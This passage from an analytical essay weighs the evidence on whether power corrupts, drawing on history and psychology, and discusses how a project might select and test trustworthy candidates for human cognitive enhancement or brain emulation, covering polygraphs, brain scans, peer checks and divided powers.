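Bendahan's experiments deserve more weight on this point because the leaders had power over real money, whereas a student who remembers being captain of a hockey team gains no power by doing so. The two sets of findings may still be compatible, since honesty and moral identity are different traits, and 168 leaders may be too few to detect a moderate protective effect.

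### Studies that prompt people to feel powerful

Much of the research on power has relied on prompts like DeCelles's, and Giurge and colleagues warn that such prompts may hint at what the researchers expect. Some well-known results have also failed to replicate. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* records that Many Labs 3, a large replication project, found no evidence that feeling powerful makes people worse at taking other people's perspective. *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1* (Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk, 2017) repeated one of the original experiments with several groups. Only one group's results leaned in the predicted direction, and the combined result was compatible with a moderate effect in either direction.

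Other studies had similar trouble:

- *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"* (2019) repeated a study of 113 people with 295. It found only part of the original effect on stereotyping, and no support for the claim that power makes people readier to act.
- In the first two of three studies in *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, standard prompts had no significant effect even on how powerful people felt.
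- Ranehill et al. (2015) found that people who stood in an expansive pose felt more powerful, but their other results differed from those of the original study.

Lammers et al. defend recall prompts by arguing that their effect depends on how easily the memory comes to mind. That could explain some of the failures, but it also makes the prompts a worse substitute for real power, since a prime minister knows she is in charge without having to recall a particular memory. The failures cast doubt on a convenient method of studying power, but they are weak evidence about what real power does to people.

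Reviews that combine many studies have linked power to both good and bad behaviour. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* (2026) describes one led by Tyler Sabey, covering more than 400 studies and nearly 270,000 participants. It linked power to helping others and speaking up, but also to aggression and sexual harassment. Sabey thinks power, like caffeine, strengthens whatever is already there. Zhang and Wei (2023) combined 132 samples and found that power is associated with more unethical behaviour, while status, the respect a person gets from others, is associated with less. Perhaps people who value respect behave well to keep it. If so, an enhanced person who had power but no longer cared what ordinary people thought of her would lack that reason for restraint.

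Being seen may matter for a similar reason. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results from 14,871 people and found no significant overall effect of feeling powerful on helpfulness. In public, however, people who felt powerful were 0.75 standard deviations more helpful than those who didn't, while in private they were 0.37 less helpful, though the private result fell just short of statistical significance. These two estimates rest on only ten public results and 13 private ones. Some of the signs in the paper's data may also be wrong, because several negative effects are listed beside ranges that are entirely positive. If the pattern is real, examiners who watch a powerful person will see her behave better than she does in private.

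### Leopold II in Belgium and the Congo

Researchers cannot put someone in charge of a country as an experiment, but Leopold II ruled two, with very different limits on his power. He became King of the Belgians in 1865. The constitution required a minister to countersign his official acts, and parliament controlled the budget. He often resented these limits but worked within them. During his 44-year reign, Belgium restricted child labour and gave every adult man a vote, though some men got extra votes for property or education.

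From 1885 Leopold was also the sole owner and ruler of the Congo Free State, a territory more than 70 times the size of Belgium. He governed it by decree without ever visiting, and no parliament could stop him. His agents set quotas for wild rubber and took women hostage until their husbands delivered it. Soldiers cut off people's hands to prove they had not wasted ammunition. Historians' estimates of the population loss range from about one million to more than ten million, partly because nobody had counted the inhabitants beforehand.

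Leopold II's reigns over Belgium and the Congo overlapped for 23 years, so his age, upbringing and character were the same in both. Character alone can't explain why the Congolese fared so much worse than the Belgians. The case fits better with the idea that power reveals people than with the idea that it changes them, though the Belgian constitution would have hidden many changes in him. He inherited the Belgian throne but spent years trying to get a colony, which partly supports the idea that bad people seek power.

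The two populations also differed in ways that had nothing to do with the constitution. Leopold, like many Europeans of his time, regarded Africans as inferior. He was heavily in debt, and bicycle and car tyres had made rubber very valuable. Companies in the neighbouring French Congo also took hostages and forced people to gather rubber, although France was a republic with an elected parliament. The Congolese in both territories had no vote and almost no way to make Europeans listen. Checks on a ruler protect the people who can use them, so if enhanced people governed themselves by a careful constitution that gave ordinary people no part, it might protect ordinary people no better than the French constitution protected the Congolese.

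### Rulers who gave up power

Some people have given up great power. George Washington resigned command of his army in 1783, when he might have tried to seize the government, and left the presidency after two terms. Juan Carlos inherited most of the dictator Franco's powers in 1975 and helped Spain become a democracy. The Roman emperor Diocletian retired in 305. These cases don't resolve the earlier doubts about whether humans routinely turn down takeovers. Nobody has a full list of people who had the chance to seize power, and we hear least about those who never tried.

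People who give up power may still have abused it. The Roman dictator Sulla resigned after publishing lists of his enemies and rewarding anyone who killed them. Diocletian began a severe persecution of Christians two years before he retired. Washington gave up power over his fellow citizens, but he kept the 123 people he owned enslaved until he died, freeing them only in his will. An examiner who knew only his record in public office might have trusted him with power over anyone.

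### How an enhanced ruler would differ

History may be a poor guide to how enhanced people would behave, because they could differ from past rulers in how they get power, how much they depend on others, and what they lack.

Past rulers often had to win brutal contests to gain power. A project that chose carefully whom to enhance could therefore produce someone safer than the historical record suggests. But this advantage disappears if a company founder beats her rivals to the technology and chooses herself, because she too has won a contest. Careful selection would also do little about the changes that power may cause once someone has it.

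Rulers' dependence on their followers is harder to assess because it has worked both ways. Rulers needed soldiers, clerks and tax collectors, who sometimes refused orders or told others about them. E. D. Morel, a clerk at a shipping company, helped expose abuses in the Congo Free State after he noticed that the company's ships brought back rubber and ivory but carried out mainly guns and ammunition. Belgium took the colony from Leopold in 1908, after years of campaigning. Suppose a secret crime needs the help of 1,000 officials, and each has a 0.5% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one exposes it is about 99%. If all 1,000 are copies of one emulation and think alike, the chance might be no higher than 0.5%.

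Rulers have also been cruel because they depended on other people. Stalin killed many officials because he feared that they would turn on him, and rulers have robbed whole populations to pay their armies. A ruler who needed no helpers would have less reason to do either, and backups would reduce an emulation's fear of assassination. But such a ruler would also have less reason to keep anyone healthy, educated or content. On balance, an enhanced ruler who doesn't need followers seems more dangerous, because needing them restrains every kind of bad ruler but drives only the fearful ones to cruelty.

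The most hopeful difference is that enhanced people may face less scarcity. Leopold wanted money, Hitler wanted farmland in eastern Europe, and Stalin seized grain partly to pay for factories while millions of peasants starved. A radically enhanced person who could produce almost anything cheaply would have little to gain by robbing her neighbours. Abundance would not restrain a sadist or a fanatic, and it would help less if she cared about being above everyone else, since no technology can put everyone at the top. Scarcity would also return if emulations copied themselves until their wages barely covered the cost of their hardware.

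Death also limited past tyrannies, but an emulated ruler might escape it. Stalin and Mao died in office, and their successors abandoned some of their worst policies. Althaus and Baumann worry that a malevolent dictator could become immortal by uploading his mind. Even a kind ruler who never died would be a danger if power slowly changed her, because no successor would correct her mistakes.

A project could reduce these dangers by requiring several unrelated people, including some ordinary ones, to agree on important decisions, but this would work only while the enhanced people couldn't ignore the ordinary ones. The project can more easily control whom it enhances or emulates, because it can choose them before any of them has that power.

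## Choosing who is enhanced or emulated first

The choice of who goes first matters least for modest enhancement, because each treatment makes only one person more capable. If a treatment raises a dishonest man's IQ by 30 points, other people can have the same treatment later. But an emulation can be copied, so if a company emulates him and hardware is cheap, there could be a million of him within weeks.

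*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) describes an emulated contract lawyer who lets investors copy her as long as each copy can earn enough for a life worth living. Unless somebody stops them, her copies would put many other lawyers out of work, and a large share of contract lawyers would soon be copies of her.

Early emulations might also keep their lead because they would have more experience, lower costs and a record that employers trusted. An emulation that runs at 1,000 times human speed and starts a month before its rivals has 83 more years of experience. Hanson thinks billions of copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost every kind of job if scanning a brain costs far more than copying an emulation, or if even the earliest emulations can run very fast. In *The Age of Em*, he adds that the most successful clans, or groups of copies of the same person, would know one another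 well and discriminate against rarer ones.

He argues that delaying emulation would increase this advantage, because computers would keep getting cheaper. If one emulation needs 20,000 advanced chips, as the memo on emulation and the AI transition estimates, nobody could copy the first emulations widely, and latecomers would have time to catch up.

Nobody could copy a radically enhanced person in this way. But if she were the only one able to design the next improvement, she could decide who else got it.

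### What a project might look for

In *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, Shulman (2012) says it would be reassuring if the first widely used emulations were mentally stable, humane, and loyal to the existing order or to the human population. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* suggests choosing people who have spent long careers helping others, are skilled at introspection, get good reports from close friends and relatives, and show signs of empathy in their faces and movements. In his paper on superorganisms, Shulman expects the best candidates to be productive and to have suitable values and views about personal identity.

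Each criterion has a good reason behind it, but people could also meet it for the wrong reasons:

| Criterion | Why a project would want it | Who else might meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | A kind person who can't solve the problem leaves the danger in place | A brilliant person who wants power |
| Concern for others | Rules can't cover every new situation | Someone who did charity work to be admired |
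| A record of keeping costly promises | Others must be able to rely on her when breaking her word would pay | A gangster's loyal assistant |
| Stability | Isolation or strange surroundings could break her, and all her copies might break in the same way | Someone too rigid to admit a mistake |
| Acceptance of copying and deletion | She won't fight a reset, or another copy of herself | Someone who thinks little of any life, including her own |

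The last criterion needs the most care. Whatever a volunteer's reasons for accepting her own deletion, a project should find out whether she would impose deletion on people who don't share her view.

### Why a kept promise might outlast kindness

A commenter on *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* argues that promise-keeping could matter more than kindness, because a person's kindness may be directed at different people as their abilities grow. An ordinary kind woman helps the people around her. If she became vastly more capable, she might start to ask what would be kindest overall, including to people she could create. Suppose the energy and materials that support one town could instead run a million happy emulations. The commenter thinks nearly every kind of utilitarianism would then favour using the town's resources, and even the atoms in its residents' bodies, for something else, so she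 could reach this conclusion without becoming any less kind.

A promise to the residents specifies whom she must not harm. She may come to think that a million emulations would be happier than the residents are, but she would still be bound by her promise. The commenter therefore expects that many, perhaps most, of the successes with this kind of plan would involve someone who keeps a commitment while becoming far more capable.

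The essay's author replied that a very kind being probably wouldn't kill people for their atoms, since killing people isn't kind to most of them, and that only a being that wanted to maximise pleasure would do it. That is a fair point about the most extreme case, but kindness can also lead people to break their word in much less extreme ones. For example, the doctor who released her drug design without approval did so out of kindness.

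However, a very clever person can find loopholes in almost any wording, so a promise helps only if she wants to keep its spirit. People may also keep their word because they would lose friends or business by breaking it, and that reason disappears once they no longer need anyone. This is why the commenter wants promises that people kept at a sacrifice and without expecting a reward. Such promises are hard to find. If a man spends 15 years secretly paying for a dead friend's son to go to school, examiners will learn of it only by luck.

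The commenter gives marriage as an example of a commitment that can survive a lot of growth. But couples usually grow together, while an enhanced person would have to stay committed to people who could no longer follow her work or help with it. A good record may also be better at predicting how someone will behave at first than how power will change her, as honesty was in Bendahan's experiments.

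The essay agrees that commitment is important but offers no principled way to select for it, and names only one person who has clearly shown it, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Whether or not this is right about him, a project would need a better method than picking someone its founders already admire.

### How much selection can achieve

Suppose a project tests a large number of people and takes the top 1%. If scores follow a bell curve, these people average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean on the test. Nobody knows how well any test predicts trustworthiness in someone with great power, but suppose the correlation is 0.3. Their average trustworthiness is then

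0.3 × 2.7 ≈ 0.8

standard deviations above the mean. The typical person selected would be more trustworthy than about 79% of people, even though she scored higher than 99% of them. About one in five of those selected would be less trustworthy than the average person, and only about one in 18 would really belong in the top 1%.

Selection would be better at keeping out the worst people. Only about one in 1,800 of the people selected would come from the bottom 1% for trustworthiness. This assumes the test works as well on them as on everyone else, which is doubtful because a skilled manipulator has the ability and the motive to cheat.

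Requiring ability as well leaves fewer people to choose from. Suppose 10,000 people volunteer for ten places, and ability has nothing to do with trustworthiness. The project first rejects everyone who isn't able enough and then takes the ten best scores on the same character test:

| Ability required | Volunteers left | Share of them chosen | Average trustworthiness of the ten, in standard deviations above the mean |
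|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | Top 0.1% | 1.0 |
| Top 10% | 1,000 | Top 1% | 0.8 |
| Top 1% | 100 | Top 10% | 0.5 |
| Top 0.1% | 10 | All | 0 |

A project that needs people of very rare ability might be unable to select for character too. If 10,000 people volunteer and the project requires the top 1% for ability, 100 remain. If only one in ten of those also accepts being copied and deleted, ten are left, and a project that needs ten people will have to take them all.

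If the project recruited from a larger pool of ten million people, it could require the top 0.1% for ability and still have 10,000 to choose from. It could also improve the test, since doubling the correlation would double every figure in the last column. But the table assumes that volunteers are, on average, as trustworthy as other people. If they averaged half a standard deviation below the mean, the project that required the top 1% for ability would end up with ten people of roughly average trustworthiness.

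### Who comes forward without deliberate selection

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen lists the possibility that people who use intelligence amplification early, despite several reasons for caution, will be unusually willing to ignore such reasons. They might also be reckless, selfish or overconfident. Parents who choose it for their children might be more inclined than others to enlist those children in their own causes. Governments that allow it despite international pressure might also be more willing to defy limits on AI.

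The first volunteers for destructive brain scans would probably also be unusually tolerant of risk. Hanson thinks many of the first emulations might be cryonics patients, whose bodies or brains were frozen after death, if it were easier to get legal permission to experiment on them. Examiners could read about these people's lives but couldn't interview them.

Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021), in *The dark path to eternal life*, tested the fear that emulation would appeal to callous people. They asked 1,007 English-speaking adults to judge a fictional scientist who copies his brain into a computer, leaving his body lifeless. Approval correlated with Machiavellianism (0.18) and psychopathy (0.15), but its correlation with narcissism was about zero. It correlated more strongly with willingness to harm one person to save several (0.26). The people most drawn to emulation may therefore lean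 towards the kind of ethics that worried the commenter on promises.

If the wish to be emulated had the same correlation of 0.18 with Machiavellianism, about 3% of the keenest 1% of volunteers would be in the top 1% for Machiavellianism. But the participants judged someone else's choice and weren't asked whether they would make it themselves. They came from an online panel that didn't represent the general population. The researchers had predicted a link with psychopathy, which proved weak, and examined Machiavellianism only in an exploratory analysis.

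Danger can also attract the right people. People who donate a kidney to a stranger accept a risk that most people refuse, and they get little in return. A project might attract more people like them if it offered no wealth or authority.

Employers would choose differently. Hanson expects the first scans to be of people at the peak of their careers, and most ems to be about as elite as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, he thinks there might be billions or even trillions of copies of each person scanned. In his 1994 article, Hanson expected investors to look for capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, because such people would be the most likely to repay their loans.

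A critic writing for Econlib (2016) asks why ems wouldn't mostly be copies of the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve their employers without complaint. Such people might be less likely to seize power for themselves. But a worker who never refuses an order would also obey harmful ones, and a billion copies of her could give an employer the obedient army that past tyrants lacked. Whichever prediction is right, competition would reward concern for outsiders only where it helped sales.

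### A chosen few or open access

Benson-Tilsen argues against restricting intelligence amplification to people whom somebody considers good. He thinks there is a strong moral case for sharing any method that works. He also argues politically that withholding a method, even if morally right, would be the sort of act that justifiably causes a lot of conflict, so a member of society in good standing shouldn't do it. Governments might also rush to build advanced AI if a rival enhanced its own people without sharing the method. The case for sharing is strongest for reprogenetics, because parents would want the same techniques to protect their children from disease. He doesn't think inventors have to share a method with everyone immediately, but he wants equal access once the expensive early stages are over.

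The objection to open access is that it also helps the people most likely to misuse enhancement. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, describe an argument by the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu that a morally corrupt minority could abuse cognitive enhancement, so society should pursue moral enhancement first. By this argument, if moral enhancement is far off, society has a reason to consider opposing further cognitive enhancement. John Harris objects that opposing it would delay progress that saves lives. Gordon and Ragonese add that this could also delay moral enhancement, which people still have to invent.

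Suppose ten million people gain 30 IQ points, and one in 100,000 of them wants to kill as many people as possible. Then 100 would-be killers become more capable, but so do nearly ten million people who could try to stop them. Benson-Tilsen hopes the majority would restrain the minority. It probably would for crimes such as fraud, but it might fail against someone who could release a pathogen before anyone had a vaccine.

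For modest enhancement, open access is still the better policy, with tighter controls on dangerous materials. Millions of people already have that much ability, and a government that tried to pick the morally deserving would probably favour its own supporters. Benson-Tilsen's argument doesn't extend as easily to emulation or radical enhancement. If anyone could emulate himself and make a million copies, one malevolent person could create an army of them, and the majority might not have time to respond. There is a good case for limiting who goes first, even though this gives the people who choose a lot of power.

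### One person or a varied group

The first group can be limited and still include several people. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* favors a cohort because a single superintelligent human might go in a strange direction through personal quirks or lack of company.

Whether a group is safer than one person depends on what its members can do alone. Suppose 5% of the people who pass selection would misuse great power, so a project that chooses one person takes a 5% risk. If it chooses ten people whose characters are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one would misuse power, which is worse if any member can act without the others. But if six of the ten have to agree before anything happens, the chance that at least six would misuse power is about three in a million. A project should therefore choose a group only if it can also stop members from acting alone.

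It is hard to keep the first enhanced people independent of one another. *HIA and X-risk part 2* describes how they could become a close community whose members make the same mistakes and check one another less. Society might also trust them too much because they all agreed. Choosing the ten highest scorers on one test would make this worse if the test favoured people with similar backgrounds and opinions. Ten copies of one excellent person would not protect against these problems. It would be worth accepting slightly lower scores to get people from different countries, professions and moral traditions, including some who disliked the project.

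### Who has the standing to choose

A volunteer can consent to her own emulation but not on behalf of the people who will have to live with her copies. The people likely to choose who goes first all have interests of their own. A founder may choose herself or her friends, and scientists may overvalue people like themselves. A government may care mostly about loyalty to the existing order, which is not the same as loyalty to the human population. In the United States in 1850, for example, loyalty to the existing order included returning escaped slaves to their owners.

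No one has a clear right to make this choice for everyone, but some procedures would be easier to defend than others. The choosers could publish their criteria in advance and bar themselves and their relatives from selection. People from other countries, and people who would never be enhanced, could have a veto. A project racing against competitors might refuse to wait for their approval, so the veto would probably have to be part of an international agreement.

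The choosers could also draw lots among everyone who passed. In the example with 10,000 volunteers and no ability requirement, taking the ten best scores gives an average trustworthiness of 1.0, while drawing ten at random from the top 100 gives 0.8. The lottery loses little trustworthiness and makes it much harder to slip in a favourite. But the choosers would still have to decide who had passed, and after the first enhancements they might be judging people much cleverer than themselves.

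## Checking the trustworthiness of people cleverer than their examiners

Most tests of people depend on the examiner having some advantage over the candidate, such as a driving examiner's better knowledge of the rules of the road. An examiner judging a much cleverer candidate may have no such advantage. The candidate may work out what each question is for, which answers would count against her and how the examiner will interpret a pause. A dishonest candidate could then give the same answers as an honest one.

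Trustworthiness is also harder to test than ability. Someone who can't solve an equation can't pretend for long that they have, but an untrustworthy person can do everything a trustworthy one does until it benefits them to stop.

*HIA and X-risk part 2* extends the problem from examiners to society as a whole. Courts, schools and employers have experience with the usual range of people, and very intelligent people with unusual brains or upbringings might fall outside it. Society might then be worse at understanding what they were doing and at noticing when they were lying, overconfident or sincerely mistaken. A lie detector wouldn't reveal overconfidence or sincere mistakes. Benson-Tilsen doesn't estimate the size of the effect, but it is probably small for a gain of 30 IQ points, since employers already supervise people that clever.

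People are poor judges of honesty even among equals. *Influence of Stimulus Layout and Social Presence on Deception-Related Eye Movements* reports that they tell lies from truth with roughly 54% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%. Political experience doesn't seem to help much. Althaus and Baumann quote Churchill as saying that Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, but that he didn't think he himself was wrong about Stalin. Truman also believed that Stalin would keep his agreements.

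### Before and after the change

A project could examine volunteers before it enhances them, while they are no cleverer than their examiners. This is the best time to look for a history of fraud or cruelty. But examiners can't tell at that stage whether the procedure will alter a volunteer's values, what she will do with options she has never had, or how power will affect her. The project would still need to check her after the procedure.

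Checks made after enhancement test the enhanced person herself, but they may be less accurate because she is now better at passing them. Comparing her answers with those she gave before enhancement would reveal an accidental change that she didn't try to hide. It would reveal much less if she remembered her old answers and repeated them.

Examiners would also struggle to find out how much accuracy they had lost, because to count a test's mistakes they need to know who is really untrustworthy. *The unassailable nature of ground truth in scientific research* makes this point about polygraph examiners. If a second examiner reviews a case and disagrees with the first, that doesn't prove an error, because both have only given an opinion about the facts. With enhanced people, examiners might learn the facts only after a betrayal.

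### How well existing methods work

Many employers use integrity tests, which are questionnaires about honesty, theft and attitudes to rules. Van Iddekinge and colleagues (2012) combined 104 studies of them in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*. Scores correlated at 0.42 with misconduct at work when employees reported their own, but at only 0.15 when researchers used employers' records. The higher figure partly measures candour, since people who admit to stealing on one form tend to admit it on another. The lower figure misses anyone who was never caught. The true value probably lies between them, so the correlation of 0.3 assumed earlier for choosing candidates is not pessimistic.

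Measures of malevolent traits have a similar weakness. A trained rater completes the Psychopathy Checklist, the best-known measure of psychopathy, from an interview and the person's files. One part covers callousness, manipulation and lack of guilt, and the other covers impulsiveness and an unstable way of life. Leistico and colleagues (2008) combined 95 studies and found that the impulsive part predicted misconduct better, with an effect of 0.60 standard deviations against 0.38 for the callous part. Yet Althaus and Baumann think the most dangerous people are callous and have good self-control. Such people rarely get a diagnosis, because they have no reason to see a therapist and courts seldom convict them. They can also lie in interviews and on questionnaires.

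The polygraph records bodily responses, such as heart rate, while someone answers questions. Fear of exposure affects these responses, but so does anxiety about the test. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of the evidence for the US government, used 57 studies to estimate the test's accuracy. The test distinguished lies from truth much better than chance but far from perfectly when examiners asked about a specific incident and the people tested had not been trained to beat it. The council expected screening to be less accurate, because examiners must ask vague questions about a whole career.

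Screening job applicants is harder still, since the examiner has to predict conduct from past acts of a different kind. The National Research Council found no plausible theory connecting past acts such as drug use with leaking secrets later. It also found essentially no evidence that the polygraph improves on predictions from other methods. *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019) reviewed the later research and concluded that the council's main findings still stand, although supporters now claim at least 90% accuracy.

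Another kind of polygraph test looks for signs that someone recognises a detail only a guilty person would know. In *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph*, this test correctly classified 15 of 17 guilty people and 15 of 17 innocent ones. But the examiner had already excluded five of the 39 tests after seeing signs that people were trying to beat them. Three of those five people were guilty, and if they count as missed, the test caught 15 of 20 guilty people. This method is of little use for judging trustworthiness, because someone who might seize power in ten years has no guilty knowledge yet.

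Polygraph sessions do produce confessions, but the National Research Council found no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a real polygraph than with an inert machine they believe is real. The benefit depends on candidates believing that the test works, and a candidate cleverer than the examiner has probably read the research and may not believe it.

Brain scans have not solved the problem. *Integrating Brain Science and Law* notes that claims of 90% accuracy for functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain, come from tests of willing and fairly relaxed people in controlled conditions. In many experiments the researchers tell people when to lie, and *Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions* warns that the results may not extend to someone who chooses to deceive for gain. One recent experiment, described in PsyPost's *brain signals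 can reveal when a person is preparing*, used electrical signals from the brain to work out which kind of personal information each participant was lying about. It was right for 24 of 32 people, wrong for one and inconclusive for seven, but the participants had again been told to lie. *Castles in the Sky?* (Rustad and Brennen, 2026) reviews 20 years of research and concludes that functional MRI is unsuitable as a lie detector. Findings about groups don't show whether one person told a particular lie, and uncooperative people can easily defeat the method.

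Friends and colleagues have seen a candidate when she wasn't taking a test. *An Other Perspective on Personality* (Connelly and Ones, 2010) combined 263 samples and found that other people's ratings predicted job performance and academic achievement considerably better than people's ratings of themselves. Knowing someone closely made raters more accurate about some traits, but hardly helped with agreeableness, the trait closest to kindness. Althaus and Baumann add that a malevolent person may have charmed her friends or paid them to lie. Examiners should therefore also look for people she had no reason to impress, such as former subordinates.

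A long record of good conduct is hard to fake, because a fraud has to behave well for years, but it includes only what somebody saw. Robert Hanssen worked for the FBI for about 25 years and attended Mass regularly, and he sold secrets to Moscow on and off for most of that time. Even if a hospital pharmacist really has been honest for 20 years, examiners can learn little from that about how she will act when she can copy herself.

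### What a good test would let through

Suppose 10,000 people apply to a project and 1% of them are untrustworthy. A test catches 80% of the untrustworthy people and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It rejects 80 untrustworthy people and 495 trustworthy ones. It passes 9,425 people, of whom 20, or 0.21%, are untrustworthy. If enhancement halves the test's detection rate to 40%, 60 untrustworthy people pass and make up 0.63% of those who pass, compared with 1% if there were no test.

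These assumptions are generous. Researchers often describe a test by its accuracy index, the chance that it will give a randomly chosen liar a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen honest person. An index of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. If scores follow bell curves, the test in the example has an index of about 0.96. The National Research Council plotted 52 sets of laboratory results on the polygraph beside curves with indexes of 0.81 and 0.91. If every test wrongly flags 5% of sound people, the results for the same 10,000 applicants are:

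| Accuracy index | Untrustworthy people caught | Untrustworthy people passed | Their share of those passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 (the example) | 80 | 20 | 0.21% |
| 0.90 | 57 | 43 | 0.46% |
| 0.84 (the example with detection halved) | 40 | 60 | 0.63% |
| 0.81 | 34 | 66 | 0.70% |
| 0.50 (chance) | 5 | 95 | 1.00% |

Even after enhancement halved its power, the imagined test would do about as well as a polygraph does on ordinary people in a laboratory.

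A stricter test catches more untrustworthy people but also rejects more trustworthy ones. The National Research Council considered a case with ten spies among 10,000 employees and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90. If the test were strict enough to catch eight spies, it would also flag 1,598 loyal employees. A lenient version would flag only 39 loyal employees but miss eight of the ten spies. The council thought this choice unacceptable for government laboratories, which would have to investigate or lose skilled staff. A project with thousands of suitable volunteers could be stricter, since the trustworthy volunteers it rejected would still have their old jobs. It couldn't be as strict if only a handful of people had the ability it needed.

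A second test with the same error rates would leave only four untrustworthy people among about 8,900, if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. They probably wouldn't be, because the 20 untrustworthy people who passed the first test are likely to be better than average at deceiving examiners. Adding a different kind of evidence, such as reports from former subordinates, would help more. The council saw good theoretical reasons for combining methods but found no serious studies of how well this works. It also warned that officials who trust a test too much may relax their other precautions.

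### Testing copies and inspecting brain states

Examiners could learn much more about an emulation than about a biological person. They could start every test of an emulated woman from the same saved state, using resets like those Shulman describes, so that she never learned from earlier tests. They might let one copy find an unguarded bank account and let another overhear that her supervisor had died. If she behaved well in 3,000 different situations, they could be 95% confident that she would misbehave in no more than about one in 1,000 similar ones. But if 1,000 copies each faced one such temptation a day at work, one of them might still betray her employers every day.

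The test situations would have to be varied and convincing. Identical copies in identical circumstances will do much the same thing, so testing 3,000 of them would amount to one observation. A woman who suspected a test would behave well whatever her values were, and she might wait to betray anyone until a situation arose that examiners couldn't have faked. If she could never tell tests from real life, she might stay honest, but she might also ignore a real emergency because she assumed it was staged.

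Engineers could also record the activity of every neuron in the model, stop it at any moment and run the same moment again. They would no longer have to measure a brain through the skull, but they would still have to work out what the measurements mean.

*Distinguishing deception from its confounds* (Lee, Niu and colleagues, 2024) shows how easily such a reading can go wrong. The researchers scanned 33 people who had to recommend one of two ways of dividing money to a partner who couldn't see the amounts. In one game, a selfish player had to lie by saying that the option worse for the partner would earn the partner more. In the other, players only said which option they preferred, so they could be selfish without lying. A program trained on the first game could tell a person's average brain activity during lies from that during truthful choices 78.8% of the time. It also identified selfish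 choices in the second game 69.7% of the time, although nobody had lied, and the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant. It did no better than chance at distinguishing lies from choices that were merely selfish. It had apparently learned to detect selfishness, or something else the two games had in common.

Lee and colleagues then partly fixed the problem by training the program to detect lies while forcing it to fail on the second game. Some brain regions still carried useful information afterwards. To read values this way, researchers would need a comparison for everything they might mistake for the value they want to find. For example, they would have to separate a teacher's concern for her students from her wish to be admired, her fear of losing her job and her habit of following rules.

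*Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector* gives a more general reason for caution, which is that one brain state can accompany many mental states, and vice versa. Values are harder to find than lies because they are dispositions. A woman who would betray her colleagues for enough power may not be thinking about it today, so nothing in her present brain activity would show it. The disposition would have to be stored in the strengths of the connections between her neurons, mixed up with everything else she has learned.

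Researchers would also need examples to learn from. Althaus and Baumann point out that studies of malevolent brains usually begin with diagnosed psychopaths, who differ from malevolent people who have escaped detection. No brain recordings exist of emulations that gained great power and abused it.

Engineers could still test an emulated person's honesty without reading her values directly. They could start two copies of her from the same state and let one believe that a supervisor was watching while the other believed she was alone. If only the second copy stole, the engineers would know that fear of discovery had kept the first one honest. They could run this experiment without a theory of how brains store values, but it would fail if either copy guessed its purpose.

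### Consent and privacy

People who want sensitive jobs already accept intrusive checks that they would not accept for a routine job. Althaus and Baumann note that before someone gets a top-secret clearance in the United States, investigators interview former spouses, friends and neighbours, read medical and psychiatric records, and sometimes use a polygraph.

Inspecting an emulation would expose much more private information. A volunteer's memories could include her sister's affair and her friend's illness, and neither the sister nor the friend agreed to let engineers look. A project should at least limit who can see the recordings and how long anyone keeps them. It should also tell volunteers what kinds of situations it will stage and rule out cruel ones, such as convincing a mother that her child has died.

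A copy who doesn't know she is in a test can't ask to leave it, so someone independent of the project would need the power to stop it for her. She should also learn the truth afterwards. Resetting her to an earlier state would prevent that. A volunteer who refuses to let anyone inspect her mind may value her privacy, and examiners shouldn't treat her refusal as evidence of guilt. But the project could reasonably decline to emulate her, because nobody has a right to be copied a million times.

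A trusted test would also be useful to bad governments. Althaus and Baumann worry that officials could falsely label their opponents psychopaths, and that people might be judged on their brain scans instead of their actions. Candidates would need a way to challenge a result, so examiners would have to disclose some of how the test works, which would make it easier to beat.

### Checks that don't need a cleverer examiner

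One safeguard that works even if nobody can tell what a person is really like is to have people of equal ability check one another. If an enhanced engineer hid a flaw in a design, ordinary inspectors might miss it, but another enhanced engineer could find it and explain it to them. Courts do something similar when each side's expert criticises the other's evidence in front of a jury, although a persuasive expert sometimes wins with a bad argument. The checkers should come from rival groups and gain something by finding faults. Copies of the same person would share her original flaws, but they might notice if one of them had changed.

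The first enhanced person would have no equals to check her. A project could avoid this by enhancing several people at once and raising their abilities in small steps, so that the examiners at each step were only slightly less capable than the people they examined. But small changes in values could still add up, as with Gandhi's pills.

Dividing powers requires even less understanding. Some banks make employees take two consecutive weeks of holiday each year, because many frauds need daily attention and come to light when someone else does the work. The colleague who fills in needn't be cleverer than the thief. A project could let an enhanced chemist design a drug but give other people control of the laboratory that makes it. If 0.63% of those who pass the test are untrustworthy, and an action requires two of them chosen at random, the chance that both are untrustworthy is about one in 25,000.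 An untrustworthy person might still deceive an honest partner, so colleagues should let even an ordinary person refuse a plan simply because she doesn't understand it.

A project could also grant authority gradually, starting with decisions that other people can reverse. This would catch people whose conduct gets worse as their power grows, as many leaders' conduct did in Bendahan's experiments. It would miss a patient person who behaved perfectly until the last step, so some powers should stay divided however good anyone's record is.

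An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would finish a ten-year trial in less than four days, before most of the people her decisions affected had noticed any result. The project should therefore measure trials in calendar time. It should also let each grant of authority expire unless several people renew it, so that nobody has to prove misconduct to end it. Enhanced children would go through something like this anyway, since parents, schools and employers give all young people responsibility gradually.

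## Enhanced children and their freedom to choose other work

As children grow up, they gain authority over their own lives and other people's, and at around 20 most of them decide what work to do. A project can tell an adult volunteer what the job is and let her decline, but an embryo can't agree to anything, and the person it becomes may want to do other work, such as playing the cello.

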